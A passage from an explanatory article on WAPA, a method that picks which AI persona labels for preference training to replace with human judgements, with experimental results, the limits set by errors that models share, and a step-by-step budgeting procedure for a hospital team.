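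| Gain when $\rho=1$ | 0.033 | **0.049** |
| Gain when $\rho=-5$ | **0.0111** | 0.0065 |

The hospital asks the first carer instead of the second, whose label is more likely to be badly wrong, because a curvature of −5 gives extra priority to badly represented people. The first carer's utility then rises to about 0.73, and the last factor falls from 0.335 to 0.285. The method then calculates which comparison to send next.

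Always taking the largest gain gives the best possible result here for a fixed number of labels, because each answer changes only one persona's utility and each further answer from the same person brings a smaller gain. The proof applies to the estimated welfare, so the result is only as good as the reference models' estimates.

### What a fifth of the labels recovered

Ding and colleagues tested the method on four collections of personas from the FSPO project, each with 67 to 77 personas and more than 600 comparisons per persona. A small Qwen model supplied the labels, and three larger models served as references. WAPA replaced 20 per cent of the labels with the dataset's own, which were treated as correct. The researchers then trained the Qwen model with DPO, keeping the original probabilities for the other 80 per cent.

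The resulting models recovered 75 to 86 per cent of the gap in average predictive utility between training only on AI labels and training only on true ones. With the African personas, for example, utility on new questions was 83.4 per cent with AI labels, 84.8 with WAPA and 85.0 with true labels. Because the gap is small, recovering most of it changed few predictions, and the share that were correct rose from 75.2 to 77.6 per cent. Replacing a random 20 per cent of the labels gave about half of WAPA's gain.

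With a Llama model, true labels made a bigger difference, and WAPA recovered only 28.5 to 33.1 per cent of the gap. Replacing labels at random would have produced at least 70 per cent of that gain.

The welfare settings mattered less than the estimates of error. Changing the weights and the curvature clearly changed who received accurate labels, but after training, no measure of utility for the original personas differed by more than 0.13 points across the four settings tested. A hospital that gives one group more human labels can't assume that the trained model will serve that group better.

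The main caveat is that the "human" labels in these training experiments came from the FSPO dataset, where a language model, rather than people, judged on behalf of invented personas. The experiments therefore show that some models can predict where a small model will disagree with another model, which may be easier than predicting where it will disagree with a human carer.

Ding and colleagues used real answers only to test the selection step, and did not train a model on the result. The answers came from OpinionQA, a collection of survey responses, and covered 3,130 Americans who each answered the same 30 questions. The table shows the share of the labels' total error removed by replacing 20 per cent of the labels, with equal weights and $\rho=1$.

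| How the 20 per cent were chosen | Synthetic personas | Real survey respondents |
|---|---|---|
| At random | about 20% | about 20% |
| By WAPA | 46–47% | 27–28% |
| With the true answers already known | 81–82% | 34–36% |

WAPA still beat random choice with real people, but by much less. Even perfect selection could not have helped much, because the small model made very bad predictions about real respondents so often that its errors were not concentrated in a few places.

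### Errors that all the models make

WAPA can also miss the labels that most need replacing. Suppose the base model and the reference models all put the chance that a carer prefers one page at 0.9, but carers like her choose it only 10 per cent of the time. WAPA estimates the error at 0.09, when the true expected error is 0.73, so it ranks the comparison near the bottom of the list for replacement. The priority for badly represented people doesn't help her either, because the method also overestimates her utility.

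*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Bang and colleagues found the same pattern in survey estimates. When their best model was off by more than five percentage points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93 per cent of the time. Combining all sixteen models gave an estimate as accurate as surveying 25 people, while the best model alone matched a survey of 23.

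Ding and colleagues showed that WAPA kept its advantage when they removed any one of the three reference models. The advantage therefore doesn't depend on a single model, but the result would be the same if all three shared a misconception. A model wrote the training labels too, so the tests may even have treated a shared misconception as correct.

The best protection is to have people judge some comparisons picked at random. The hospital can then compare the average error the reference models predicted for those comparisons with the error it finds. If the models predicted 0.09 and the carers' answers give 0.25, the models are underestimating the error, and the hospital should look at which carers account for the difference. Neither this check nor the subtraction described earlier must include comparisons that WAPA selected, because WAPA picks labels that are likely to be wrong, which would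 make the personas look worse than they are.

### A procedure for a small team

Suppose 400 carers have agreed to take part, including 40 who speak little English. The hospital has 50 pairs of letters for each carer to compare, or 20,000 comparisons in total, and can pay for 2,000 human judgements. At PRISM's rate of 58p each, the pay would come to £1,160, though letters take longer to read than short chatbot replies. The hospital could divide the judgements as follows.

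| Judgements | Which comparisons | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | One random pair for each carer | Measuring the personas' error and testing the trained model |
| 100 | Extra random pairs for the 40 carers who speak little English | Checking a group that the first 400 barely cover |
| 300 | Pairs in which a wrong choice could cause harm, such as different ways of showing a dose | Training, with no persona labels for these pairs |
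| 1,200 | Pairs with the largest expected gain | Training |

If the personas match about three quarters of the carers' choices, the first 400 judgements measure that rate to within about 4 percentage points. For the 40 carers with little English, the margin of error would be about 14 points without the extra judgements and a little over 7 with them. When the hospital calculates an overall average, it has to give the extra judgements less weight so that this group doesn't count for more than its share.

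The team can then work through these steps:

1. Set aside decisions that people should make themselves, such as whether a benefits assistant reports claimants to the fraud team.
2. Use the strongest affordable model for the persona labels. In Ding and colleagues' synthetic data, replacing the small model's labels with the average of the three reference models improved them almost as much as getting true labels for a random fifth of the comparisons.
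3. Collect the 500 random judgements before any others. Check whether the personas predict them better than the most common answer does, and better than the same model without profiles. If they don't, spend the rest of the money on people and drop the personas.
4. If the hospital only wants to know how many carers prefer each letter, apply the weighted correction and stop. It doesn't need the other 1,500 judgements.
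5. Otherwise, calculate the expected error $s$ of each remaining label, using at least two models from different developers. A spreadsheet is enough for this. Start with equal weights and $\rho=1$, and send the 1,200 comparisons to carers in batches. If the errors in a batch are no larger than those in the random sample, the estimates aren't helping, and the team should choose the remaining comparisons at random.
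6. Train one model on the human labels plus the persona probabilities, with each carer's profile in the prompt, and another on the human labels alone. Ding and colleagues' main comparison did not include the second kind of model, so it doesn't show how much the AI labels contributed.
7. Test both models on the 500 random judgements, which must stay out of the training data, and report the results for each group separately. If the model with persona labels does worse for carers who speak little English, leave out the persona labels for that group and spend the next round of money there. Collect a new random sample whenever the letters or the model behind the personas change.
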